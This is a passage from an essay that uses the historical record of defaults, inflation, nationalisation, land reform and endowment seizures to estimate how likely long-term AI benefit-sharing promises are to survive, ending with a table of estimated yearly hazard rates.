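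Russia's creditors did far worse. In early 1918, Lenin's government cancelled all the tsars' foreign debts, worth about $24 billion in 2020 dollars. Graf von Luckner and colleagues list two later settlements, with British creditors in 1986 and French creditors in 1997. Together they covered about $1.6 billion of the debt, less than 7%, and the creditors received less than that in cash. The British settlement drew on money the tsarist government had left in London. Russia paid France a lump sum of $400 million nearly 80 years after the default, when almost everyone who had bought the bonds was dead.

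Russian bonds returned 0.1% a year after inflation between 1820 and 1973, so a family that held them throughout would have roughly kept its purchasing power. Decades of high interest before the revolution made up for the loss after it. Someone who first bought in 1913 missed most of that interest and still took the loss. A promise to share AI income could fail in the same way, with early recipients doing well and later ones getting nothing, and the average over both groups would not show the difference.

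The new rulers of France and Russia also saw the old debts differently. France's revolutionaries had put the monarchy's debts on their own register in 1793, and although they later cut them, they still regarded the remainder as theirs. Lenin regarded none of the tsars' debts as his, and Mexico's Benito Juárez took the same view in the 1860s of bonds issued by Maximilian, the emperor whom France had installed. A benefit-sharing promise that everyone associates with one ruler or party may be at similar risk when that ruler or party falls.

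### Bonds with no end date

Most bonds last a few decades at most, but some have no repayment date and pay interest indefinitely. On 15 May 1648 a Dutch water board, the Lekdijk Bovendams, borrowed 1,000 guilders from a clergyman, Niclaes de Meijer, to pay for work on a river dike. It promised to pay 50 guilders a year forever to whoever presented the bond, which was written on goatskin. Yale University bought the bond in 2003, and in 2015 a curator collected €136.20 from the board's successor for 12 years of interest, according to *A living artifact from the Dutch Golden Age*. The New York Stock Exchange owns an older bond from the same board, dated 1624, which pays about €15 a year, according to *Yale's Dutch water bond* (2015).

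Goetzmann and Rouwenhorst, in *Infinity has a price*, attribute this record to the board's independence. The board could levy its own taxes and, in an emergency, call up local people to defend the dikes. In 1810, when the Netherlands defaulted after France annexed it, the water board paid its bondholders in full. Every government that has ruled the area has needed the dikes, which also helps.

The bond is less impressive than it looks. The board cut the interest rate from 5% to 3.5% and then to 2.5% during the seventeenth century, probably because borrowing had become cheaper, so de Meijer's successors get half of what he was promised. Only five such bonds from the board are known to exist. They show that a promise can last 367 years, but they provide very little evidence of how likely that is, because people rarely keep the bonds of water boards that went bankrupt.

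Britain's undated bonds, known as consols, lasted for more than 250 years. The government repaid the last of them at face value on 5 July 2015, according to the Treasury's announcement, *Repayment of £2.6 billion historical debt to be completed by government* (2015). Some of the debt behind the last consols dated from 1752, and some came from the South Sea Company, which collapsed in 1720. *Britain's Debt Restructuring, 1717–22* (Velde, 2025) finds that Parliament's commitment was still weak 35 years after the revolution of 1688, although Parliament often gets the credit for making Britain a reliable borrower after the revolution.

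The government broke no promise by repaying the bonds. Their holders could never demand their money back, but the government had the right to repay them, and did so when interest rates were low enough for it to borrow more cheaply. The Debt Management Office, which handles the British government's borrowing, notes that the government needed new legislation before it could repay some of the bonds. The legislation became law eight days after the Chancellor announced the plan.

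French governments had the same right and used it repeatedly. Between 1852 and 1902 they cut the rate on their perpetual annuities from 5% to 3%, so the yearly income of someone who kept 1,000 francs invested at face value fell from 50 francs to 30. Velde insists that this was not a default, since holders could take cash instead when a conversion was compulsory. But a promise to pay forever is worth much less if the promisor can end the payments at a price fixed in advance. A government that promised its citizens a perpetual AI dividend, with a right to replace it with a lump sum, would presumably use that right when the dividend had become most valuable.

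### Paying in full with cheaper money

The data on foreign bonds leave out inflation, one of the easiest ways for a government to escape a debt. Most of those governments owed pounds or dollars, which they couldn't print, so they had to default openly if they ran short. A government that owes its own currency can print more of it and repay the full amount in money that buys less.

The smallest debt to survive this process may be a French annuity from 1738. The Duke of Bouillon offered his lawyer, Claude Linotte, a pension for life, and Linotte persuaded him to extend it until the last of Linotte's descendants died, according to CBS News' *A Government Pension That's Lasted 271 Years*. Napoleon's government later confiscated the duke's estates and took over his debts. Velde (2009) found in *The Case of the Undying Debt* that French parliamentarians tried for years to get rid of the annuity,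 but the finance ministry considered the contract inviolable and the family wouldn't sell.

Inflation wiped out most of the annuity's value. When France returned to gold in 1928 after the First World War, the new franc contained a fifth as much gold as the old one, and the law let the state pay the annuity in new francs. In 1960 the government replaced every 100 francs with one. By 2010 the annuity paid €1.20 a year, according to *The case of the undying debt* (2010), and nobody had been collecting it.

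Inflation can erode a government's promise even without a war. Suppose a government promises each citizen $1,000 a year forever, and prices rise by 2% a year, the Federal Reserve's target. After *t* years, the payment will buy as much as $1,000 × exp(−0.02*t*) buys today. That is about $497 after 35 years, $135 after a century and $2.48 after 300 years. By then the government will have paid $300,000 per claim without missing a payment, but the total will be worth only about $50,000 in today's money. People alive in the first century will have received 87% of that value.

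Actual inflation has often been higher. Britain issued 4% consols in 1927, partly to refinance debts from the First World War, and by the time it repaid them in 2015 it had paid £1.26 billion in interest on £218 million of bonds, according to Oneindia's *Britain to repay part of First World War debt*. British prices rose more than fiftyfold over the same period, so the £100 an investor got back bought less than £2 had in 1927.

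Linking the payment to prices would fix this, but recipients would still fall behind if the economy grew. Suppose average income is $100,000, so a $1,000 payment is 1% of it, and income grows by 2% a year after inflation.

| What the government promises | Yearly payment after 100 years, in today's money | As a share of average income |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000, fixed | $135 | 0.02% |
| $1,000, rising with prices | $1,000 | 0.14% |
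| 1% of average income | $7,389 | 1% |

Only the last version keeps letting people share in the wealth from AI. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the sooner the other two become trivial. A fixed sum might be fine for a payment meant to last ten years, but over centuries it would effectively phase the payment out.

The weakness of a share of income is that somebody has to measure the income. In 2005 Argentina gave its creditors securities that would pay out whenever the economy grew fast enough. In 2014 it changed the way it calculated national output, reported growth for 2013 that fell just short of the threshold, and paid nothing. Holders of the securities, whose contract was under English law, sued in London and in 2023 won about €1.3 billion. Citizens suing their own government in its own courts over its own statistics would have a harder time.

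### What lenders can withhold

Lenders have some power over governments, because a government that defaults may want to borrow again, but that power is limited. Argentina returned to international markets in 2016, a few months after emerging from its seventh default, and soon sold a 100-year bond, which it restructured in 2020. Graf von Luckner and colleagues note that larger losses for lenders may delay a country's access to new loans, but investors have usually come back.

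Lenders return after a default, but they charge more. Meyer and colleagues found that bonds from countries with a history of repeated default returned 7.1% a year after inflation, compared with 5.6% for other foreign borrowers. So lenders protect themselves not only by refusing new loans, but also by charging unreliable governments more from the start. They can also sell their bonds if they get nervous.

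Unlike bondholders, people waiting for AI benefits haven't lent the government anything, so they can't refuse it a new loan or ask for higher interest to make up for the risk. If the government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it may not need much of their work or taxes either. This is the main reason to be careful about applying the bond data to AI promises. Governments that paid back half of what they owed often hoped to borrow from the same people again.

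Citizens would have the advantage of being numerous. In 1794, when France was at war and facing revolt at home, the revolutionary government decided not to repudiate the monarchy's life annuities because too many people owned them, according to Velde. It reduced only the most generous ones, to rates that matched the owners' life expectancy. Three years later, a different government included the life annuities in the two-thirds cut.

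## Shares, land and other private property

While a citizen waiting for a government payment needs the government to act, someone who already owns shares or land mostly needs it to leave them alone. But governments took a great deal of private property in the twentieth century, and war and inflation ruined the value of much of the rest.

### The stock markets that stopped

American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2025, according to the bank UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). At that rate, $1 grew to about $3,300 in real terms. People may treat this history as normal because the United States now accounts for about 62% of the value of the world's stock markets.

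*Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) compares share prices from 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. Over 75 years, $100 grows to about $2,350 at the American rate and about $180 at the median rate. These figures leave out dividends, which *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) puts at a little over 2% a year in recent decades.

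Survivorship bias means judging a risk only by the cases that lasted. It is a particular problem with stock markets because researchers tend to start from markets that have prices today, which leaves out those that closed for good. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier version of the study, describes three ways of building a world index for 1921 to 1995. Counting each market only since its last interruption gave a return of 5.35% a year. Including prices from before the interruptions, but no loss for markets that closed permanently, gave 4.86%. Also assuming that those markets lost half their value gave 4.74%. Over the whole period, an investment would grow to about 47 times its original value at 5.35% a year and about 31 times at 4.74%.

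The difference is small for a century with so many revolutions because a world index spreads the damage across countries. If a country makes up 5% of the index and its market is wiped out, a global investor loses 5% once, or about 0.07% a year over 75 years, while someone invested only in that country may lose everything.

Researchers disagree about how much investors lose when a market closes. According to *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2014), the published study assumed a loss of 75%, but Białkowski and Ronn argue for 100%. They would also count a total loss in Germany from 1933, Austria from 1938 and France from 1940, because a regime that strips people of their civil rights can take anyone's property at any time.

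This seems too harsh as a description of what the average shareholder got back. German shares lost 88% of their real value in the Second World War and its aftermath, then rose by 4,373% between 1949 and 1959, according to Credit Suisse (2015), which published an earlier edition of the yearbook. Białkowski and Ronn accept that their figure is an upper limit. But they are right that a price index can't show who owned the shares. The Nazi government had forced Jewish owners to give up theirs, so other people gained from the later recovery. A trust for an unpopular group could lose everything even if the index never recorded a total loss.

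Russia after 1917 and China after 1949 are the clearest cases of total loss. Credit Suisse assumes that domestic shareholders in both countries got nothing, although a few Chinese companies may have kept some assets abroad. Each revolution was a common shock, a single event that ends many promises at once. The new governments also took land, factories and bank deposits and cancelled government bonds, so owning several kinds of property in one country would not have helped much.

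Dimson and colleagues report that shares beat bonds in all 21 countries with continuous records since 1900. That group excludes Russia and China, whose records stop. Including them, as any account of the period should, gives 23 countries, of which two, or about 9%, wiped out their shareholders. Even this sample makes history look better than it was, because it leaves out Poland, Hungary and other countries whose markets communist governments closed in the 1940s.

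### Losing money without a revolution

Shareholders can also do badly over long periods in rich countries, even without confiscation. In *Stocks for the Long Run*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) studied this risk using about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries. To limit survivorship bias, they classified countries as developed using information available at the time, and they kept the periods of war, hyperinflation and market closure that other researchers often omit. They then built thousands of possible 30-year histories from randomly chosen stretches of the record.

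In these simulations, an investor had a 12.1% chance of ending 30 years with less than they started with, adjusted for inflation. The chance was 1.2% using only American data. In the worst 5% of cases, $1 became $0.47 or less, and in the worst 1%, $0.14 or less. In the best 5%, it became $23.30 or more.

Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and over the next 30 years its shares lost 21% after inflation. An investor who knew only the American record would have put the chance of a result that bad at 0.5%. Anarkulova and colleagues simulate holdings spread across a whole national market, and a foundation with shares in one AI company takes a bigger risk than an investor with such holdings.

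Long-run returns on shares can depend heavily on the industry, and American data give a rough idea of how much. Between 1900 and 2014, $1 in tobacco shares grew to over $6 million before inflation, and $1 in shipbuilding and shipping to $1,225, according to Credit Suisse. The data include only industries that survived the whole period. British canals are a closer match for a new technology that is overtaken by a newer one. Their shares lost more than 70% of their value in the 25 years after the Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825.

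An industry can shrink without ruining its shareholders, though. Railways fell from 63% of the American stock market in 1900 to less than 1% today, yet Dimson and colleagues find that their shares beat the market. A foundation that holds AI shares for a century therefore doesn't need AI companies to dominate the economy throughout, but it does need the company it invests in to avoid being ruined as the canals were.

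### Nationalisation

The political scientist Stephen Kobrin counted the times that developing countries forced foreign companies to give up ownership, and Michael Minor extended the count to 1992. A single act could cover one company or an entire industry. Governments carried out 136 of these acts in the 1960s and 423 in the 1970s, with a peak of 83 in 1975, then 16 from 1980 to 1992.

Kobrin estimated that by 1976 governments had taken only about 5% of the foreign-owned firms in developing countries, mostly in oil, mining, utilities, banking and plantations. Manufacturers were at less risk, especially if they relied on a parent company abroad for technology or customers, because a government that took the factory would not get either.

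Rich countries nationalised similar industries, usually taking them from their own citizens. After the Second World War Britain took over its railways, coal mines, utilities and steelworks. Railway shareholders received government stock that paid 3% a year and was valued at roughly the market price of their shares. That was close to full compensation in 1948. When the government redeemed the stock 40 years later, inflation had eroded more than 90% of its purchasing power.

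Compensation elsewhere ranged from reasonable to none. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of Aramco, its main oil company, in stages between 1973 and 1980. In 1971 Chile deducted $774 million in past "excess profits" from the compensation due to two American copper companies, and concluded that it owed them nothing for the largest mines. The military government that seized power in 1973 settled with both companies. Cuba has never paid for the American property it took after its revolution. A U.S. government commission has certified nearly 6,000 claims for that property, worth $1.9 billion before interest.

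Governments that did pay often offered book value, which is what a company's accounts say its assets cost, minus depreciation. Venezuela paid about $1 billion on this basis when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976. The companies lost the profits they had expected from the oil still in the ground. Book value would be an even worse deal for the owners of an AI company, because most of its market value comes from the future profits investors expect. Its main physical assets, chips, also lose book value quickly.

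### What investment treaties changed

Investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to an international tribunal without asking the investor's home government for help. West Germany and Pakistan signed the first modern one in 1959. In 2012 Argentina seized 51% of YPF, its largest oil company, from the Spanish company Repsol. Repsol began treaty arbitration, claimed $10.5 billion, and in 2014 accepted $5 billion in Argentine bonds.

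The treaties probably don't explain why nationalisation became rare. Countries had signed fewer than 400 of them by the end of the 1980s, when nationalisation had already become rare, and signed nearly 1,500 more in the following decade. By 1980 many governments already owned the mines and oilfields they wanted. They also badly needed foreign money during the debt crises of the 1980s.

Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment either. In 2019 a tribunal awarded the American oil company ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion for projects that Venezuela had taken over in 2007, and years later the company was still trying to collect most of it.

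Investment treaties protect only foreign investors, which limits their use in securing a promise to share benefits. An American foundation that lost its shares to the American government could sue only under American law. A foreign trust with shares in the same company might have a claim under a treaty, but the United States has investment treaties with only about 40 countries, few of them rich. Governments can also cancel treaties, as India did with most of its investment treaties in 2017. Existing investments typically stay protected for another 10 to 20 years, but the promise is meant to last for centuries.

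### Land reform

Governments took far more from landowners than from foreign companies. The political scientist Michael Albertus has assembled data on land reforms around the world since 1900. Five of the largest or best-known reforms had very different terms.

| Reform | Land affected | What owners could keep | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1917–1992 | About half of the country | Small and medium-sized farms | Little or none for most owners |
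| Japan, 1946–1950 | Over a third of farmland | About 1 hectare of rented-out land in most areas, and all forests | Fixed prices that inflation made almost worthless |
| China, 1950–1952 | Over 40% of farmland | The same share as other villagers | None |
| Taiwan, 1953 | About a sixth of farmland | About 3 hectares of average rice land | 70% in bonds payable in crops or their value, 30% in company shares |
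| Peru, 1969–1980 | Roughly 40% of farmland | Up to 150 hectares on the coast | Mostly bonds, which hyperinflation later destroyed |

Albertus found that dictatorships redistributed much more land than democracies. He argues that landowners in a democracy can often block reform through parliament, the courts or the local officials who would have to carry it out. A dictator who doesn't depend on the landowners can ignore all of these, and may want to destroy the landowners' power because it rivals his own. Peru's reform came from generals with few ties to the great estates, and Japan's came from an American occupation that didn't depend on Japanese landlords.

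Owners escaped land reform if they had little land, an exempt type of land or political allies. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos limited his 1972 reform to rented rice and corn land, which spared the sugar and coconut estates. Large landowners in Brazil, who had many allies in Congress, kept most of their land throughout the 20th century.

Spreading property widely does not always protect it. Chinese peasants received plots of land in the early 1950s and lost them to collective farms by the end of 1956, even though there were hundreds of millions of owners and nobody in the villages was rich by then.

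Albertus also found that many governments gave peasants land while withholding full ownership. Mexican villagers could farm the land they received, but until 1992 they could not legally sell or mortgage it. They depended on officials for credit and permission to make changes, which helped the ruling party keep their votes. A government that gave its citizens AI shares they could not sell or vote would have a similar hold over them, even if the dividends arrived every year.

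### Keeping the title and losing the value

Counts of nationalisations and land reforms leave out cases where owners keep the title but lose much of the value through taxes, price controls, new shares or government orders.

An ordinary tax is not expropriation, but even a modest yearly tax on an asset's value adds up. The 2.5% tax that Altman proposed in 2021 would take half of each company in about 27 years. Taxes can also take property much faster. From 2003 the Russian government claimed more than $20 billion in taxes from Yukos, then the country's largest oil company, and auctioned its main oilfields to collect the money. The shareholders still had their shares when the company ceased to exist in 2007. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague decided that the real aim of the tax claims had been to bankrupt Yukos and awarded its majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

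Price controls work more slowly. In 1947 the Indian state of Bombay froze many rents at their 1940 level. Landlords kept their buildings, but after fifty years of inflation the rent often didn't cover repairs, and some of the buildings fell down. A government could similarly freeze the price a compute trust charges for the use of its chips.

Dilution can look like an ordinary investment. In August 2025 the U.S. government converted $8.9 billion of grants for the chipmaker Intel into about 10% of the company. It paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. Expropriation is too strong a word for this, because Intel agreed to the deal and might not have received the rest of the grants otherwise. But shareholders had expected Intel to get the same money without giving up any of the company. Sanders's bill would dilute shareholders on a much larger scale and pay nothing for the shares.

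A government can also take control of a company without taking its profits. In September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the company would move technology and production abroad. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers began to run short. The owner kept its legal claim to the profits, but for several weeks owning the company did not guarantee control over it.

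In a country with strong courts, these methods are probably more likely than seizure. They are also harder to count, so the steep fall in nationalisations after 1980 may overstate how much safer property has become.

### Would a government take AI assets?

Governments most often took assets that were large, easy to see, hard to move and held by few owners. Oilfields and great estates have all four properties, as did the monasteries. This profile is rough, because only Kobrin's count compares what governments took with what they could have taken.

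A large AI data centre would be hard to move out of a government's reach. Its buildings and power lines can't be moved, and shipping the chips to another country would be slow and conspicuous. A government could also stop them at the border. Such a data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city, and a handful of companies own most of the biggest ones.

A seized data centre would be less attractive to a government than an oilfield. A well can produce for decades with equipment that many companies can supply. A data centre needs new chips every few years, mostly from Taiwan, along with specialised engineers and constantly updated software. In this respect it resembles the factories that governments left alone because those factories depended on a foreign parent company. A government that wanted computing power for a war or an emergency might not mind,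 since it would need the chips for only a year or two. Otherwise, it would probably do better to tax the data centre or order the owner to give government work priority.

Shares in AI companies are harder to classify. They are valuable enough to tempt a government to seize them, and they are easy to find because a single central depository handles nearly all publicly traded American shares. Moving the shares abroad does not protect them if the company stays, because the government can change the law under which they exist. The main protection is that tens of millions of Americans own shares in the big listed technology companies through funds and pensions, and most of them can vote. But wide ownership did not protect Argentina's pension accounts, which the government took over in 2008. Millions of people owned the accounts, but about ten firms managed them, so the government could take everything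 with one law.

A foundation's stake has less protection than ordinary shares. The OpenAI Foundation's 22.5% stake is a single block, its value is publicly known, and no individual citizen owns any part of it. If a government took the stake and promised to spend the income on the public, it could say that the beneficiaries had lost nothing. Revolutionary France made a similar argument when it took the church's land and promised to provide for the poor.

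## Estimating the yearly risk from the historical record

The only data for estimating an AI trust's hazard rate come from past trusts, governments and property owners. Estimates based on this history differ by a factor of almost a hundred.

### A googol or nothing

The economist Robin Hanson argued that people in the distant future are ridiculously easy to help. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes his calculation that a 2% annual return over 12,000 years multiplies an investment by a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), even allowing for a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone receives it. He was challenging people who say they care about distant generations. He thought they would be eager to invest if they cared even a little.

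At 2% a year, $1 grows to about $10^103 in 12,000 years, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of the investment lasting that long gives it an expected value of $10^100. But those odds imply a constant risk of failure of only 0.06% a year, and the essayist Gwern Branwen thought the true rate was far higher. Gwern cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, which works out at 4.6% a year. At that rate, the chance of lasting 120 centuries is 0.01^120, or 1 in 10^240, and the expected value of the same $1 is almost nothing.

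The two answers are so far apart because an investment's expected value grows at roughly its rate of return minus its hazard. With a 2% return, the expected value eventually becomes vast if the hazard is below 2% and falls toward zero if it is above 2%. Even after 300 years, the expected value of $1 would be about $320 at Hanson's implied hazard and about 0.04 cents at Gwern's.

Gwern's evidence was mostly ancient and medieval. The Islamic world had tens of thousands of waqfs, and very few survive. Greek and Roman cities had many endowed temples and other institutions, and Gwern knew of none that still exists. Most of India's Buddhist foundations disappeared too.

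However, 4.6% can't be the hazard for every endowment. At that rate, the chance that Merton College would last from 1264 until today was about 1 in 1.8 quadrillion, and several other colleges are nearly as old. The figure could still be a fair average for organisations in general, if most fail early and a few tend to last much longer.

### Trammell's replies

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that patient donors should usually invest most of their money and give it away later, which would be bad advice if the hazard were 4.6%. He replied to Gwern that the founders of some failed charities may not have meant them to be permanent, that the charities did not fail independently, and that the case against perpetual funds holds only if the risk grows with a fund's size.

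Gwern had the stronger argument about founders' intentions. Few people endowed a monastery or an annual mass expecting it to stop after two centuries, and Islamic law ruled out temporary waqfs. Hardly any of these institutions closed because they had reached a planned end date.

It is harder to settle whether larger fortunes face more risk. Gwern thought that they attract people who want to seize them, as the English church's land did. Trammell pointed to pogroms as evidence that people with little property also lose it, and Gwern answered that the poor have almost nothing to take. In the podcast *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell accepted that risk might rise with size, but noted that a large fund can also spend more on lawyers and other protection. He did not know which effect was stronger.

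English history supports both. Henry VIII took the rich monasteries and spared most of the poorer colleges, but many of the chantries the Crown took were tiny. Some related evidence comes from a simulation of Old World states, *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, which found that very large states did not last correspondingly longer. They had fewer rivals able to invade them but were more likely to collapse from within.

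If risk does grow with size, a fund that saves its income could be much less likely to last. Suppose a fund grows by 2% a year, and its yearly risk of ending starts at 0.1% and grows in proportion to its size. It has about a 39% chance of lasting 150 years, compared with 86% if the risk had stayed at 0.1%, and about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 300 years. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because a government is more likely to notice a fund's share of the economy than its absolute size, and that share stays the same if the economy also grows by 2%. A fund that pays out its income each year would avoid most of the problem.

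### A billion failures from one shock

Trammell's point about independence matters most when estimating the yearly risk from history. Suppose waves of expropriation, such as regional conquests, occur at random at a rate of 0.5% a year, and each one wipes out every endowment in the region. An endowment's chance of lasting a thousand years is then exp(−0.005 × 1,000) = exp(−5), or about 0.7%.

Now suppose the region has a billion small endowments instead of one. Each still has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years, but they all survive or fail together, so there is a 99.3% chance that none will last that long. A historian who found no survivors and treated the billion failures as independent would conclude that an endowment's chance of lasting a millennium was at most about 3 in a billion. That would require a hazard of at least 2% a year, four times the true rate.

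Gwern did not see the relevance, because real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and property. If a billion of them failed, Gwern wrote, that would be valid evidence of how durable waqfs are, and correlation would change the confidence interval but not the percentage. Trammell answered that any number of closures is compatible with a low yearly hazard if the same event caused them all. He said he wasn't suggesting that anyone had split up a waqf.

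Gwern is right that correlation doesn't bias the percentage. If historians could observe thousands of such regions, about 0.7% of all the endowments would survive, whether or not the endowments in each region failed together. But if they do fail together, a single region gives a survival rate of either 0% or 100% rather than 0.7%, so the main problem is the width of the confidence interval.

Even a weak correlation between failures makes the record much less informative. If the correlation between any two endowments' survival is *r*, then *N* endowments provide about as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, 50,000 waqfs provide about as much information as 100 independent ones if *r* is 0.01, and about as much as 10 if *r* is 0.1.

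Trammell's example leaves out endowments that fail on their own, as at least some of England's medieval hospitals did before the Crown began closing them. An endowment's hazard is the rate of common shocks plus the rate of individual failures. Records of many institutions are good evidence about individual failures, because each institution is a fairly separate case. But one common shock can hit many institutions at once, so the evidence about common shocks depends on how many independent shocks there were and the number of years in which they could have happened.

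Gwern also has more than one shock as evidence. The Roman temples, the Indian monasteries and the Ottoman waqfs disappeared in different centuries and for different reasons, so they are a small sample but better evidence than a single shock would be.

The distinction also affects whether several funds are safer than one. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, show that keeping copies greatly reduces the total risk if the copies fail independently. If ten endowments each have a 0.5% yearly risk of failure and fail independently, there is a 6.5% chance that at least one lasts a thousand years. If that risk comes entirely from shocks that destroy all ten at once, the chance is 0.7%, the same as for a single endowment.

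### Updating on a handful of shocks

A standard method combines a starting guess about the rate of common shocks with a small amount of data. The guess is a gamma distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible rate is. Its average is *a*/*b*, where *a* and *b* are its two parameters. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 200 gives an average rate of 0.5% a year, with roughly the confidence of someone who had seen one shock in 200 years.

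The data are *n* shocks in *T* independent region-years, where a region-year is one region observed for one year. For any rate *h*,

- the starting curve is proportional to h^(a−1) × exp(−bh)
- the chance of seeing the data is proportional to h^n × exp(−Th).

Multiplying these gives another gamma distribution, with parameters *a* + *n* and *b* + *T*. The new average rate is (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *T*). Averaging exp(−*ht*) over the new distribution gives the chance of getting through the next *t* years without a shock:

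S(t) = ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + n).

Charitable endowments in England, France and Turkey from 1200 to 2000 give a rough example. Treating the three countries as independent gives 2,400 region-years, with one shock counted in each country: Henry VIII's closure of the monasteries, the French Revolution, and the Ottoman government's takeover of the large waqfs in 1826. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 200, the new average rate is 4/2,600, or about 0.15% a year, and the chance of getting through 300 years without a shock is (2,600/2,900)^4, or about 65%.

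The answer changes a lot with the number of shocks and region-years.

| Independent region-years (*T*) | 1 shock | 3 shocks | 6 shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 59% | 35% | 16% |
| 2,400 | 80% | 65% | 47% |
| 4,800 | 89% | 79% | 67% |

We could easily count six shocks instead of three by treating the seizure of the chantries as separate from that of the monasteries and adding Henry V's seizure of French-controlled priories in 1414 and Mehmed II's takeover of waqf villages in the 1470s. The figure of 2,400 region-years is just as debatable. It is too high if religious and political upheavals spread from one country to another. On the other hand, the example uses these three countries because they had famous seizures, which biases the estimated rate upwards. A fair sample would also include places where nothing similar happened.

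The starting guess matters much less here. Starting with an average rate of 5% (*a* = 1, *b* = 20), close to Gwern's figure, gives 63% instead of 65%.

Counting institutions instead of shocks would make the estimate look far more precise than it is. Suppose England's 800 monasteries were on average 350 years old when Henry closed them. That would be 800 failures in 280,000 monastery-years, a yearly rate of 0.29%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27% to 0.31%. Treating the closures as one shock in 800 years, with the same starting guess as before, gives an average rate of 0.2% and a 95% range of 0.02% to 0.56%. The central estimates are fairly similar, as Gwern would expect. But the chance of surviving 300 years is 93% at the low end of the second range and 19% at the high end.

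These estimates cover only common shocks. If the endowment also had a 0.5% yearly risk of failing on its own, its chance of lasting 300 years would fall from 65% to about 14%.

An institution's own record can also provide evidence. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why things that have lasted a long time should often be expected to last longer, even if they are not getting sturdier. The longer something survives, the less likely it is that its yearly risk was high all along. With *a* = 1, *b* close to zero and no failures so far, the formula becomes *T*/(*T* + *t*), so something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T* years. Norway's 36-year-old oil fund would have about an 11% chance of lasting another 300 years.

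Ord warns against relying on this kind of formula for extremely long periods. It works only if hazards very close to zero are possible, which matters a great deal over Hanson's 12,000 years. The example with three shocks in 2,400 region-years happens to give almost exactly Hanson's 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through that period. Adding an unavoidable risk of 0.1% a year, perhaps from nuclear war, would cut the chance to about 1 in 160 million. Over 300 years, the same extra risk would only reduce the chance from 65% to 48%.

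### Published estimates

In the podcast, Trammell tentatively put the combined rate of expropriation and purpose drift at 0.5% a year. He had taken what he called a cursory look at institutions from the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly clear values, and they tended to go about 200 years before drifting. Some medieval religious orders, for example, began with vows of poverty but had palaces two centuries later. He left out family trusts, which did badly, because he thought a large modern foundation would not resemble one. Leaving them out seems reasonable, but an informal search is also likely to miss institutions that failed early and left few records.

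The researcher Michael Dickens also arrived at 0.5% for institutions, relying partly on Trammell and partly on Anders Sandberg's estimate that a state has a 0.5% chance of ceasing to exist each year. Sandberg's estimate measures the survival of states, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure for institutions. Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* defines a state by its centralised institutions, which extract resources from a population by force and impose rules on it. A charity can outlive those institutions, as the Dutch water board did when France annexed the Netherlands, or lose everything while the state remains strong, as the English monasteries did.

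It is also unclear whether the risk to a state stays constant as it ages. Washington State University describes a study of 324 premodern states, led by Marten Scheffer, which found that the risk of ending rose steeply for the first two centuries and then levelled off. If this applied to modern states, an average yearly risk of 0.5% would be too low for a country as old as the United States. But an earlier study of 42 empires, mentioned by the website Resilience, found no effect of age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* also found a roughly constant risk for agrarian civilisations, so a constant rate is a reasonable simplification.

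Dickens's estimate for expropriation alone is much lower. Two of 23 countries, Russia and China, have had nationwide expropriations since 1900, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.07% if every country counts equally and 0.05% if larger markets count for more. Dickens doubled the second figure to 0.1% to allow for governments that target particular people or institutions, but suspected that this was too high.

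For a developed country, Dickens thought the nationwide risk was probably below 0.05%, because none of the countries that were developed at the time had such an expropriation. There is too little data to establish this. Even if all 21 of the other countries had been developed throughout the 118 years, that would be only about 2,500 country-years, and a true rate of 0.12% would still produce no shocks about 5% of the time. The country-years were also not independent, because the same world wars and depressions affected most of these countries. The shocks in Russia and China may not be independent either, because the Soviet Union supported the Chinese communists.

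In 2020, Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated the yearly risk that a fund that might last for centuries would lose its assets. His preliminary range was 0.1% to 4%. He based the lower figure on estimates of existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) and the upper figure on the rate at which American nonprofits close. A commenter objected that many disasters would destroy a fund without threatening humanity, and suggested about 1%. Hoeijmakers largely agreed and revised his model. He also guessed that a committed donor with good trustees had a 2% yearly risk of drifting from their values.

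| What ends the promise | Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 300 years |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an organisation (Gwern) | 4.6% | 1 in a million |
| Closure of an American nonprofit (Hoeijmakers's upper limit) | 4% | 1 in 160,000 |
| A committed donor's values drifting (Hoeijmakers) | 2% | 1 in 400 |
| Expropriation or purpose drift (Trammell) | 0.5% | 22% |
| End of a state (Sandberg) | 0.5% | 22% |
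| Expropriation, including targeted seizures (Dickens) | 0.1% | 74% |
| Nationwide expropriation (Dickens) | 0.05% | 86% |

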